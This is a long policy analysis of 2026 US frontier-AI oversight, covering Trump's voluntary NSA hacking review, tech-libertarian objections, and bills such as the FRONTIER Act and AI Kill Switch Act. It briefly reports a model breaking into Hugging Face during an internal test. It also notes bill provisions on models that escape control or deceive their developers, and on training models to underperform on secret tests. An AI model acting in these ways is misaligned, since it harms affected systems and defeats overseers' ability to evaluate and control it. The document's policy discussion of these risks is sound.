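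The analyst began with a familiar objection to approving AI models like drugs. A drug has a fixed, known formula, so scientists can test it and expect the next batch to behave the same way. A model's behaviour changes with further training, with how people use it and with the systems it connects to. Researchers also disagree about how to measure some of the harms. Hacking is easier to test, because a software flaw either exists or doesn't, and the model either exploits it or fails to. A regulator could base a legal threshold on hacking tests much sooner than on an estimate of how much a model would help someone make a bioweapon. The analyst concluded that, for hacking, the remaining obstacle to compulsory review was political. On this view, the order's main fault is that Trump left the review voluntary.

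This argument works better for models that succeed at a hacking test than for models that fail one. A model that breaks into a test system has shown officials that it can, but one that fails may not have had the right tools or enough time. Nguyen warned that a model that looks unremarkable in isolated testing could become a potent weapon inside an automated system with access to real networks. A benchmark can therefore justify reviewing a model, but it is much weaker evidence that a model is safe.

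Officials would also have to keep adjusting the threshold. James Sanders of CNAS explained that a fixed threshold would cover a growing share of models as more companies learn to build capable systems, while one that rises over time would cover only the most advanced. A rising threshold would keep the NSA's workload manageable, but it would let through models as dangerous as those that alarmed officials a year earlier. Keeping the threshold secret makes it easier for officials to change, but outsiders then have more difficulty judging whether the changes were justified.

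A mandatory system would need a standard that companies can know in advance, and they can't know a classified one. Tech Policy Press published a proposal that would partly solve this by keeping the detailed hacking tests secret but publishing a simpler screen based on computing power or capability. Export controls already do something similar, using public measures such as processor speed so that sellers know when to expect scrutiny. With a public screen, developers would know whether to expect a review, but nobody would get help training a model to do badly on the secret tests.

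Even with such a screen, a benchmark is only one part of a regulatory system. Trump's order doesn't explain what officials should do if they find a model unacceptably risky, as Transformer acknowledged, or how to settle a disagreement with a developer about whether a model is covered. It is also debatable how much of the system is new. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' summary, *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026), called the benchmark a "sturdier foundation" for model review than Biden's order. That's probably right as far as measuring danger goes, because Biden relied on training compute, which is only a rough proxy for what a model can do. But CAISI was already running cyber evaluations, so in that respect Trump moved some existing work to a more secretive agency, the NSA. DeBlanc-Knowles worried that a parallel track there would leave companies unsure which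 agency to work with.

### Strengthening the order without a new law

In October, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposed two changes to the order. Mingyan (Iris) Liu, who wrote the memo, accepted the order's goals but objected that the NSA's director helps set the standard for a covered frontier model and then decides which models meet it. If the agency makes a technical mistake in either role, nobody outside it can notice.

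Liu's first proposal is for the Pentagon to appoint outside assessors from its federally funded research centres, which do long-term technical work for government. She names four candidates, including MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. These centres already have secure facilities and staff who know the agencies involved. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. Liu took this division of labour from FedRAMP, the programme through which the government approves cloud services for its own use.

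Liu's second proposal is that NIST, after consulting the NSA and CISA, publish criteria for trusted partners based on an organisation's function. At present, a hospital network or software maker cannot tell whether it would qualify, and the public cannot tell whether officials have chosen partners for their importance or for their connections.

Trump could make both changes without Congress because they would use bodies that already work with the agencies in his order. Publishing criteria would cost little and would answer a complaint that companies of all sizes share. The case for the assessors is a little weaker. The research centres are independent of AI companies, but they work for the department that contains the NSA, so they would be better at catching technical errors than at resisting political pressure. Liu admits that they would add time and expense, and the government has at most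 30 days with each model. Neither change would bring in developers that choose not to take part.

### What the order leaves out

Critics say the minimum is too narrow. The order's benchmark covers only hacking, although the framework reportedly reaches other national security risks. Supporters reasonably reply that hacking is both the most immediate danger and the easiest to test. Nitansha Bansal of the Atlantic Council made the first point, and the NYU analyst's argument supports the second. These are reasons to start with hacking, but they don't justify asking for nothing else. Biden had companies report any results on biological weapons and self-replication without waiting for an agreed benchmark, and Trump could have asked them to do the same voluntarily.

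The voluntary framework also covers only the models that developers offer for review. The Just Security analyst considered this the decisive weakness, because the companies that most need review may be reckless, controlled by a foreign adversary, or no longer interested in cooperating. Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS thought the framework could work but asked for how long, since it leaves national security to the "judgment and goodwill of a few companies".

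Supporters can reply that only a few companies train the most capable models and that most of them had agreed to testing before Trump signed any order. Reviewing those models first gives defenders more time, even if others catch up. But the added time is short. Ferren noted that researchers had already reproduced Mythos-style reasoning about software flaws with open models, and the framework does not cover the makers of those models.

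Defenders may not be able to use the time, either. Ferren thinks installing fixes consistently remains an unsolved problem, especially for school districts and water plants. CISA, which is supposed to help them, has lost about a third of its staff since 2025, according to Michelle Nie of CNAS, and Trump's 2027 budget would cut its funding by a further $707 million. A head start is worth having, but the administration has weakened the agency that would do the most to help hospitals and utilities use it.

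The order concentrates on the period before a model reaches outsiders. Developers keep changing models after release, and customers connect them to new tools, so an assessment can go out of date quickly. Developers also use their strongest models internally, often to do AI research, before anyone outside has access. James Sanders of CNAS warned that reviewing only external releases could encourage labs to keep more of their models in-house. The July break-in at Hugging Face began during an internal test, when no release had triggered a review.

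Supporters could answer that the order already lets a developer ask whether a model "under development" meets the threshold, so officials could extend the framework to internal use without a new order. But the 30-day access period ends with a planned release to trusted partners. A company that plans to keep a model for itself has no such release date and little reason to ask whether the model meets the threshold.

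## The case that the orders are an overreach

Tech-libertarians think that developers, markets and existing law should govern AI, with few or no new rules. They worry that in practice no developer can ignore the June 2026 order, although critics who want more regulation complain that developers are free to do so. Most tech-libertarians welcomed Trump's promise that he was not creating a licence, but they doubt that officials will keep it.

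### What tech-libertarians object to

Some want no new rules from anyone. Steve Scalise, the Republican House majority leader, said he didn't think Congress should pass any AI regulations, according to The Blaze's *The right approach to AI policy*, which adds that even staunch libertarians accept some. The thinking behind this position predates the current models. In testimony for the House Judiciary Committee, Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at the free-market R Street Institute, describes Europe's approach to technology as "regulate-first" and America's as "try-first".

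Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues in the Washington Examiner's *If the administration panics at every AI advance* (2026) that strict early rules for the internet could have blocked businesses nobody had yet imagined. No regulator thirty years ago, he says, foresaw online retail on today's scale. Londoño accepts a role for government, but he thought NIST's voluntary guidelines and CAISI's testing agreements were already enough and that officials had overreacted to Mythos.

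Others care more about who writes the rules than about how many there are. Days after Trump revoked the 2023 order, Londoño and McGarry (2025), in *The Five Keys for Success for the Trump Administration AI Push*, wanted AI regulation "led by Congress, not by states or bureaucrats". After the 2026 midterms, Londoño (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, saw a chance for a modest law, because the more heavy-handed bills some new members want would have to survive a presidential veto. But this group does not support every bill in Congress. When Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced one to ban superintelligence, Thierer and Nicholas Thielman attacked it in R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (2026).

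Dean Ball objects mainly to official discretion without published criteria. He helped write Trump's AI Action Plan as a White House adviser, and he is less libertarian than Thierer or Londoño. In *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch* (spring 2026), he rejected drug-style licensing because it would concentrate too much power, but he also thought that leaving AI alone was unlikely to work. Page (2026) reported in *Two Drinks with. . . The Trump Adviser Headed to OpenAI* that Ball took a job at OpenAI that June. The job gives him a stake in the argument, though he says his essays give his own views.

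These objections need different remedies. A published standard would largely satisfy Ball, but Thierer would still ask why the government needed one.

### Which objections to the 2023 order came back

Thierer objected to Biden's order the day it appeared. In R Street Institute's *White House Executive Order Threatens to Put AI in a Regulatory Cage*, he described it as the latest White House effort to make AI policy unilaterally while Congress struggled with the issue. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a pro-technology nonprofit, told a House committee that the order would add regulatory burdens to AI and to software development generally, and that its most important fault was doing so "without Congressional authorization" (Chilson 2024). The Competitive Enterprise Institute, another free-market group, thought the order might be unconstitutional. Its *Biden Order on Artificial Intelligence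 Puts Too Much Faith in Regulators* also objected that officials cannot accurately anticipate a fast-changing technology, and that the order did nothing about developers outside the reach of American law.

Thierer also warned that Biden seemed ready to turn voluntary guidelines into a "back-door regulatory regime for AI", a remark recorded in R Street Institute's *Biden touts safety in AI order that gives feds more control*. He predicted layers of "bureaucratic permission slips" before any new product could launch. In testimony for the R Street Institute, he said the order treated new AI services as "guilty until proven innocent". The predicted approval requirements never appeared, since Biden's reporting section gave officials no power to block a release. Trump revoked the order before anyone could see whether it would lead to more regulation.

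The complaint about false voluntarism returned almost unchanged in June 2026, when Thierer called Trump's order a win for the "military-industrial complex" and for the "continuing fiction of 'voluntarism'", according to Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026). He feared that officials would use open-ended orders to influence many aspects of AI, including what models may say. In Taxpayers Protection Alliance's *Taxpayer Watchdog Responds to New AI Executive Order* (2026), David McGarry compared the discretion Trump gave agencies with Biden's policy and complained that Congress had not been involved.

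Other objections became somewhat weaker under Trump's order. McGarry thought the best thing about the order was that it ruled out an approval process like the one for new drugs, and CEI also credited Trump with rejecting formal licensing. Legal authority also mattered less, because the order put no duty on companies that a court could strike down, even if they feel they have to comply.

The critics also raised new complaints in 2026, mostly about the classified threshold and favouritism. Wayne Crews, in CEI's *Trump EO on AI recognizes innovation imperative but leaves room for overreach*, worried that officials who helped choose trusted partners would be practising "industrial policy by another name". Londoño told The Register that this role could allow "potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking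 30-day government access to frontier models* noted that the Pentagon had already labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk and that Anthropic was suing.

*Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing Prior to Frontier*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that Biden's frontier provisions and SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, were a lost chance to write rules that would be hard for officials to abuse. Supporters of both measures had publicly debated how a hostile government might misuse them. Biden's order had faults, including a duty whose legal basis critics disputed, but it was clearly better than Trump's on published criteria.

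### How a voluntary review can work like a licence

In *What Should Be Done*, a late June 2026 essay in Hyperdimensional, Ball argues that the June order amounts to "de facto licensing", meaning it has the effect of a licence without a legal requirement. He begins by claiming that nobody, including the officials themselves, knew what a developer had to do before the government would be comfortable with the general release of a model as capable as Mythos. A company applying for an ordinary licence can usually read the requirements, meet them and appeal if officials still refuse.

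An official with no test to apply has to rely on judgement, and refusing is usually safer for him. The public may blame him for a cyberattack but will hardly notice a late product. Ball therefore expected the government to refuse every developer's request to release such a model until there was some standard to meet.

The June order lets the developer release the model anyway. But the developer also needs export permission and contracts from the government, and it can't know in advance what would happen if it refused to cooperate. Each release then depends on the goodwill of officials, though no law requires their approval. Reddy, in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, describes two more incentives to take part. Developers that join get a say in which customers receive early access, and because the benchmark is classified, asking the government is the only way to learn whether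 a model is covered. Reddy thinks it unlikely that a developer would decline, betting that the government won't escalate.

The 30-day limit offers less protection than it seems to. Chilson points out that the order sets no firm deadline for deciding whether a model is covered, or for the government's advice on who may have the model after the 30 days. Officials could keep to the limit and still delay a release at either point.

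Ball thought events had proved him right within a month, after the Commerce Department acted against Fable 5 and OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6 to government-approved customers. The Center for American Progress, from the other side of politics, also calls the system "voluntary" in name only.

 

The Center for American Progress traces that change to the export controls, which complicates the case against the order. Commerce acted under export law, so it could have stopped Fable 5 even if Trump had signed nothing in June. Chilson conceded that the order might improve on the informal approach, which he thought was already open to arbitrary decisions.

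Ball was too gloomy when he warned that the government's approach would break the AI industry within three to six months, as SmarterX's *The Government Says Its AI Testing Is Voluntary* reports. By December, OpenAI and Anthropic were both selling newer and stronger models to the public. The August voluntary framework may contain the standard that Ball found missing in June, but outsiders can't tell because the White House has kept the framework secret. Ball also had reason to doubt that officials could write a good standard. By his account, senior officials fired a new CAISI director who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic within days, and much of the centre's staff was reportedly under a stop-work order during the weeks after Mythos.

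He thinks delay hurts safety as well as profits. Developers learn which safeguards are too tight or too loose by watching how large numbers of people use a model, and they can't learn this from a hundred approved customers. The argument is good for ordinary safeguards, which a company can adjust after a mistake, but weaker for a model whose first serious misuse might shut down a hospital.

### Whether review favours the largest companies

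Complying with a review costs roughly the same whatever a company's size, so it burdens small companies most. A company with $5 billion in revenue can pay for lawyers and absorb a delay, but a lab of twelve engineers may run out of money. Amuse on X, a conservative newsletter, cites a 2025 Cato study by Joshua Levine that treated audits and impact assessments as natural places for regulatory capture, in which established companies shape rules to their advantage. Vice President Vance said in September that he was uneasy that the leading AI companies were the ones asking for rules.

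Lawmakers can answer much of this by setting duties according to size. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill introduced in July 2026, would require continuous outside assessment only of developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. The newsletter's own lab of twelve engineers would be exempt from that duty. The newsletter's better objection is that very few firms may be qualified to do the assessments, which would mean long queues and unexplained refusals. Opponents also fear that a regulator could lower the thresholds later. TheZvi replies in *AI #179 Part 2* that no bill can both promise never to restrict open models and deal with catastrophic risks.

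Trump's order covers models based on how well they can hack, so it has no size threshold. James Pethokoukis, in a piece reposted as Instapundit's *America’s AI Regulation Should Be Rooted in Free Enterprise Principles*, calls informal security review "dicey" for a wealthy developer and "impossible" for a startup that makes open models. But the framework reportedly leaves out open models, so it wouldn't cover such a startup, though the startup might still face informal pressure. Favouritism seems a more realistic danger in the choice of trusted partners, since a bank that gets a model early can repair its systems before its competitors do.

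### Whether review hands the lead to China

Tech-libertarians have made this argument against both orders, and it helped persuade Trump to put off signing the second. The harm a review would do depends on how large the American lead is. Suppose, for illustration, that the best Chinese models trail the best American ones by three months in general ability and six months in hacking.

On those assumptions, a full 30-day review would use up a third of the general lead and a sixth of the lead in hacking. The 90 days in the May draft would have used up the whole general lead and half of the hacking lead. If the assumed leads are roughly right, cutting the period mattered more than Ball suggested when he called it a very small concession. David Sacks, who had lobbied against the draft, called the change a "game changer" because developers could now take part without delaying their releases. That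 is plausible if the review overlaps with a company's own final tests, since it might then add almost no delay.

The delays also don't accumulate. If every American model comes out a month late, the public lead is only a month shorter, because engineers keep training the next model while officials test the current one. Lost revenue is a more serious problem. Ball says developers earn back much of a model's training cost in the few months before competitors catch up. Chinese developers don't wait for American reviewers, so a month's delay could use up a good part of that time.

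These figures leave out the trusted partners' stage. Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* notes that this stage can make the delay longer than 30 days. If it lasted two months, it would use up the rest of a three-month lead. Restrictions on foreign customers could do more damage. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that limits on releases and exports could let Chinese companies win the competition for foreign sales. A foreign buyer may accept a month's wait, but one who cannot buy the American model at all has a strong reason to try a Chinese one. The China argument is therefore fairly weak against a 30-day review and much stronger against open-ended delays and export bans.

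### Where the camp divides

Tech-libertarians disagree most visibly about federal testing. Londoño called the June order imperfect but "a step in the right direction", according to The Register's *Trump's AI E-(I)-O could let feds pick winners and losers*. Ball considered it a "small-medium" mistake and asked what intelligence agencies could do in 30 days to make a model safer. His colleague Samuel Hammond was glad of the order and worried less that it would turn into licensing. Hammond wanted CAISI to run the tests because he thought review by a spy agency would damage trust in American models abroad. Under his proposal, the NSA would contribute a private benchmark to which anyone could submit a model.

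Sacks has changed his position more than most. Ball reported in *Aviate, Navigate, Communicate* that Sacks seemed to accept a staggered release for models like Mythos even before the June order. After Trump signed it, Sacks acknowledged the danger of "bureaucratic mission creep" but did not believe that Trump would allow an "FDA for AI". That assurance covers only Trump, whose term ends in January 2029.

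They also disagree about who is to blame for the government's turn. Ball says Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, has blamed the people who warned about AI's dangers. Ball blames the advisers who dismissed those warnings, and mentions a leaked draft order that called catastrophic risk a "purely speculative suspicion". He thinks officials would have been less likely to overreact if they had prepared earlier.

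Thierer and Ball agree that the export-control action against Anthropic was a bad way to govern AI, for somewhat different reasons. Thierer suspected a political motive, saying in R Street Institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026) that the administration's priorities had apparently shifted to "taking down Anthropic". Ball accepted that the security concerns were real but objected to closing the market with no published way to reopen it. The camp has a harder time rejecting restrictions on Chinese models outright. Pethokoukis wants more competition from open models but still supports targeted rules on the AI that government systems use and on what large American platforms distribute.

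## The case that Congress should replace the orders with a law

Supporters of a statute can agree with tech-libertarians that presidential discretion is too strong and with regulation-minded critics that it is too weak. The June 2026 order gives a president no lawful way to make an unwilling developer hand over a model, but he can still use export controls and government contracts to hurt a developer he dislikes. Congress could impose legal duties on companies and, in the same law, limit what officials may do to them.

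### Why discretion is both too weak and too strong

The Center for American Progress worries most about abuse. Adam Conner, its vice president for technology policy, imagines officials secretly naming the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and refusing the Democratic National Committee. A president could also hold back one company's model while letting through a competitor's, perhaps one in which his family had invested. These cases are hypothetical, and Conner accepts that the government's action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, but he objects that outsiders cannot check. He thinks Congress may need to give the president a clear, temporary power to restrict models, subject to mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override. He wants those limits to apply whichever law officials invoke.

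Conner describes developers that comply because they saw what happened to Anthropic, but Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* argues that they comply because they gain from it. On this view, the companies have staked billions of dollars on AI and want protection from anything that would erode their lead. Under the order, they help design the framework and choose who gets early access, which gives them and the White House joint control of a market. The essay argues that making the same process compulsory would "only further lock in these dynamics".

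The disagreement affects what a good law would contain. If Conner is correct, a law could rely heavily on court review, because a company under pressure will use a right to sue. If the essay is correct, neither side of the partnership has any reason to go to court, so a law would also need rules written in public, published results and enforcement by someone outside the partnership. Some evidence supports each account. Anthropic has sued the Pentagon, while OpenAI praised the June order and then limited a launch at the government's request.

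The orders are weak because they rely on informal pressure, which works only on companies with something to lose. A developer with few foreign customers and no federal contracts could refuse to comply and lose little.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask for

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), published the day Trump signed the June order, asks Congress to pass a law that would make CAISI permanent, fund it and give it access to classified computers. Once CAISI has enough staff and expertise, developers would have to submit the most capable models for evaluation before public release. CAISI would test a model's abilities and safeguards and could recommend changes, but it could not block the release. The developer would publish the findings and its response. If CAISI missed a deadline set in the law, the developer could go ahead without penalty.

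OpenAI would make testing compulsory, where Trump left it voluntary, and would extend it from hacking to biological weapons, loss of control and AI that speeds up its own development. Like Trump, it would leave the final decision to the developer. Its plan also includes annual outside audits, incident reports, whistleblower protections and enforceable penalties. Six weeks later, Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, restated OpenAI's support for a national standard built on state laws.

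According to *Call Me A Radical* (Phillips, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on November 30, 2026 for a stronger measure, a legal speed limit on AI that builds itself. He also said that Anthropic would delay pretraining (the first main stage of training) of its next model by at least six weeks, and would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model in research on its successors. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed their own "evolving limits" the same day, arguing that without shared standards, more careful companies will lose ground to less careful ones.

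Critics suspect that large companies favour compulsory review because it benefits them. Just Security's essay describes OpenAI's approach as borrowing the state's legitimacy while "guarding the door to keep out potential competitors", a version of the tech-libertarian worry about incumbents. The suspicion is reasonable but hard to test. If Anthropic delays voluntarily, it falls behind competitors that don't, so a law that slowed everyone would help Anthropic whether or not Amodei's fears are sincere.

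Under OpenAI's proposal, CAISI would evaluate only the most capable models, which spares most startups, and a deadline would stop delays at CAISI from holding up a launch. But OpenAI also proposes that federal agencies refuse to use any frontier system that has not been through a recognised evaluation, which is more convenient for established companies. A newcomer still waiting for CAISI could sell to the public but would lose government customers to companies that had already been evaluated.

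### Whom the FRONTIER Act covers and what they must do

The most developed proposal in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican with a graduate degree in AI, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on July 23, 2026, with four co-sponsors from both parties (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute called it the strongest federal proposal so far but wanted clearer auditing provisions (statement reproduced by Capitol Releases).

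The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Biden used the same threshold in 2023, but Obernolte and Trahan also count later fine-tuning, so a developer cannot stay below it by splitting the work into stages. The bill treats open and closed models the same, whereas the August framework reportedly excludes open models. Duties increase with a company's size, and each tier includes the duties of the tiers below it.

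| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Frontier developer | Any company that has trained, or started training, a frontier model | Publish a report on each new model by the time of release; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Over three years, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework; pay for a yearly independent audit; register with the Commerce Department; summarise the risks of internal use, normally every three months |
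| Very large | Over three years, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Retain a licensed verifier, which reports at least every six months |

A company must pass both the revenue test and the spending test to enter a higher tier. A lab that raised $15 billion from investors, spent it on training and sold almost nothing would therefore remain in the lowest tier. It would not have to publish a safety framework or hire an auditor, and as long as it did not release its models, it would not have to write release reports. That seems to be a flaw, because such a lab could be among the most advanced in the world.

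The framework is a company's written account of how it finds and limits catastrophic risks. The bill defines these as foreseeable risks that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must help with a weapon, carry out a crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escape control.

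The auditor checks whether a company has followed its own framework, so a company with a weak framework can pass. The verifier judges whether the framework and the company's wider safety work are good enough. It can see unredacted records and interview staff, and it also covers models the company uses only internally. A new under secretary at Commerce would license verifiers, check that they are independent of the AI industry and revoke the licences of those whose methods become obsolete. Fathom, a group that has promoted independent verification, welcomed the plan as the start of a competitive market for verification.

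Verifiers would apply an unusual test, under which safeguards are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A verifier would have to weigh, for example, faster drug discovery against a small chance of a pandemic, and two honest verifiers could reach opposite conclusions. A company could also defend a dangerous model by making optimistic claims about its benefits.

The bill's rules on incident reporting are more straightforward. Critical safety incidents include theft of a model's weights, loss of control, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that raises catastrophic risk. The bill exempts planned tests only from the rule on deception, so OpenAI would probably have had to report the July break-in at Hugging Face within 72 hours, even though it began in an internal test. The reports are confidential, but state attorneys general can ask to receive them.

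Breaking these rules could cost a company up to $1 million per violation per day. One violation lasting a year could cost up to $365 million, about a tenth of the minimum a very large developer would spend on AI each year. Some companies might pay that, but they would find it harder to ignore an injunction, which the attorney general or a participating state attorney general could ask a court to issue.

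### Emergency orders and the courts

The bill before the U.S. House of Representatives would also give officials a power that no executive order on AI has given them. The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The process has two stages:

- A provisional order needs only a preliminary determination. The secretary must first give the company notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too close. The order lapses after 45 days at the latest.
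- A final order needs a written finding with facts and reasons. It lapses after 90 days, and the secretary can renew it only by making a new finding on the facts at that time.

A company has ten days to ask for a hearing on a provisional order, and the secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. Commerce has to show the company the information it relied on and has the burden of justifying the order. Congress gets a copy within three days. Violations carry penalties of up to $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully breaks an order faces up to ten years in prison.

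Court review gives companies limited protection. A company can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, which can set it aside if it is arbitrary or unlawful. Until a final order exists, courts can review a provisional one only on a claim that the law or the secretary's authority is unconstitutional. If the secretary let the provisional order lapse, the company might never get a ruling on whether the facts justified it. The secretary could not repeat the order without materially different facts, but a single 45-day halt could ruin a launch. If a model were dangerous, though, the limit on early review would stop a judge from releasing it before officials had finished examining it.

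The most important clause for the argument about discretion makes this procedure exclusive. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes it as the only way "any federal actor" may restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. The text names the president, and a developer could sue over any action that bypassed the procedure.

Officials could still try to avoid the clause by giving another reason. If Commerce restricted a model and said it was only keeping sensitive technology from foreign nationals, the developer would have to prove that catastrophic risk was a substantial part of the real reason. Conner wanted safeguards for any restriction, so the bill meets his demands only in part. It requires Commerce to publish its orders, but only the final ones. It allows court review after a delay, and it requires that Congress be told about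 orders but gives Congress no special power to override them.

### Three rival approaches

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, on the same day as the FRONTIER Act. Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that he wanted the government to have "clear authority and process" to shut down rogue models. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require companies earning at least $500 million a year from a costly AI system to keep the ability to turn it off. After certain incidents, the Homeland Security secretary, acting through CISA, could order a shutdown, and a company that disobeyed could face penalties of up to $20 million a day. The company could go straight to a federal appeals court, without the wait in the FRONTIER Act, but the order would stay in force during the appeal.

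Lieu's bill is also narrower because it lets officials act only after an incident has happened, whereas the FRONTIER Act lets them act on an impending one. It also excludes anything that happens during structured testing, so OpenAI could have argued that the Hugging Face break-in was not covered. A shutdown order would do little about an open model, because the company cannot switch off copies on other people's computers.

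The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493 and H.R. 10538), from Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, would go much further. It would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence and pause advanced AI development until the department had staff and rules. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the pause would cover systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold. Developers could not fine-tune such systems during the pause, which, read literally, might stop them from improving the safeguards on models already in use. After the pause, developers would need federal approval before deployment, and violations could bring up to 20 years in prison (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*).

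*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, would ban superintelligence permanently. Its definition is a problem because it includes any system that matches or exceeds human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", which some models already on sale arguably do. A court might have to decide whether the law had banned products that millions of people use.

The Hawley–Blumenthal bill, S. 2938, would require developers to undergo testing by the Energy Department and to hand over internal material, including code, training data and weights (LegisTrack's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*). The fine for violations is at least $1 million a day, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*. Officials would see more than under any of the other bills, but foreign spies would want to steal the government's copies of the industry's most valuable files.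 Senator Mark Warner has proposed a milder version, the SAFE AI Act, in which NIST would lead the testing.

### If Congress does not act

All four bills were still in committee in early December 2026. They will lapse when the current Congress ends in January, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. The FRONTIER Act had 11 bipartisan co-sponsors by mid-November (Crowell & Moring, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026). Eleven companion bills on less contentious subjects, such as research and education, cleared the House Science Committee in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow" and hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

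The partnership behind the bill now looks fragile. Politico reported in November that Trahan was rewriting it and might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes (cited in Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Her version would displace only state laws weaker than the federal one. It would also require more incident reports, and add disclosure and audits for AI systems that help build their successors with little human involvement. In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had asked the government to help develop ways to pace that kind of research, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides.

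These changes would strengthen the bill but might make it harder to pass. Obernolte and Trahan argued in June that AI policy would last only "if it's written by both parties", as quoted in DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Democrats will control both chambers from January but will lack the seats to override a Trump veto, so Trahan would still need his signature or many Republican votes.

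A new law would also take time to have an effect. Commerce would have 180 days to write the main rules, and large developers would have a year from enactment to publish frameworks. Very large developers would have to hire a verifier one year after Commerce licensed the first one that could take a client. If Trump signed the bill in January 2027 and Commerce used all 180 days, the verification duty would probably not apply until mid-2028. The emergency power would be available at once because it needs no new rules.

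Congress is slow, which is a good reason to keep some kind of order in the meantime. But that does not answer Conner's complaint about unchecked power, which Congress could address separately by passing the exclusivity clause and the court procedure on their own, or by giving CAISI a permanent legal basis. The June draft included $300 million for CAISI over three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

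### If the law goes out of date

A president can rewrite an order in days, while Congress may take years to amend a law. To let the rules change faster, Obernolte and Trahan put the general duties in the statute and leave the details to Commerce, which would review its rules for frameworks at least once a year. Under their June draft, the transparency and audit duties would also have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them. An expiry date makes lawmakers reconsider a law, but the duties would have lapsed if Congress deadlocked. The July bill has no expiry date.

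Its weak point is the computing threshold of 10²⁶ operations, which Commerce must review at least every two years but can only raise. Raising it would help if computing became so cheap that harmless models crossed the threshold. But engineers also keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing, and a model trained just below the threshold in 2028 could be better at hacking than Mythos Preview. The under secretary would have to take such efficiency gains into account but could not lower the threshold in response. The sponsors may have wanted to reassure smaller companies that a regulator would not bring them under the law later. Lieu's bill handles this better because Homeland Security would update the definition of covered technology every year and could broaden or narrow it.

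## Whether a president can lawfully bind AI developers

The three statutes a president could most plausibly use to compel AI developers date from 1950, 1977 and 2018, all before ChatGPT. Each lets the government force companies to do certain things, but lawyers disagree about how far that power covers training, testing or releasing a model.

### The steel mills and the president's own power

In April 1952, during the Korean War, Harry Truman feared that an imminent steelworkers' strike would leave the army short of weapons, so he ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. The owners sued. Less than two months later, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled against Truman, six to three.

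Justice Hugo Black reasoned that the order needed a basis in the Constitution or an act of Congress, and he found neither. Being commander in chief did not entitle Truman to seize private property to settle a labour dispute. A 1947 law already allowed him to seek a court order delaying the strike for 80 days, and Congress had considered adding a seizure power to that law but decided against it.

Judges now rely mostly on a separate opinion by Justice Robert Jackson, who thought a president's power depends on what Congress has done:

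- If Congress has authorised the act, the president has his own power plus whatever Congress can give him, and courts will rarely stop him.
- If Congress has neither granted nor refused the power, he has only his own, in what Jackson called a "zone of twilight". The outcome may depend on how urgent events are.
- If Congress has refused the power, even by implication, he wins only if the Constitution puts the matter beyond Congress's control.

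Jackson thought Truman had acted against Congress's will.

Trump's June 2026 order doesn't need a statute, because it mostly instructs officials. If he made early access compulsory without citing a statute, he would be relying on Jackson's zone of twilight, because Congress has neither allowed nor forbidden such a rule. He could point to the danger to hospitals and banks, but Truman lost the steel seizure case despite a war and an imminent strike.

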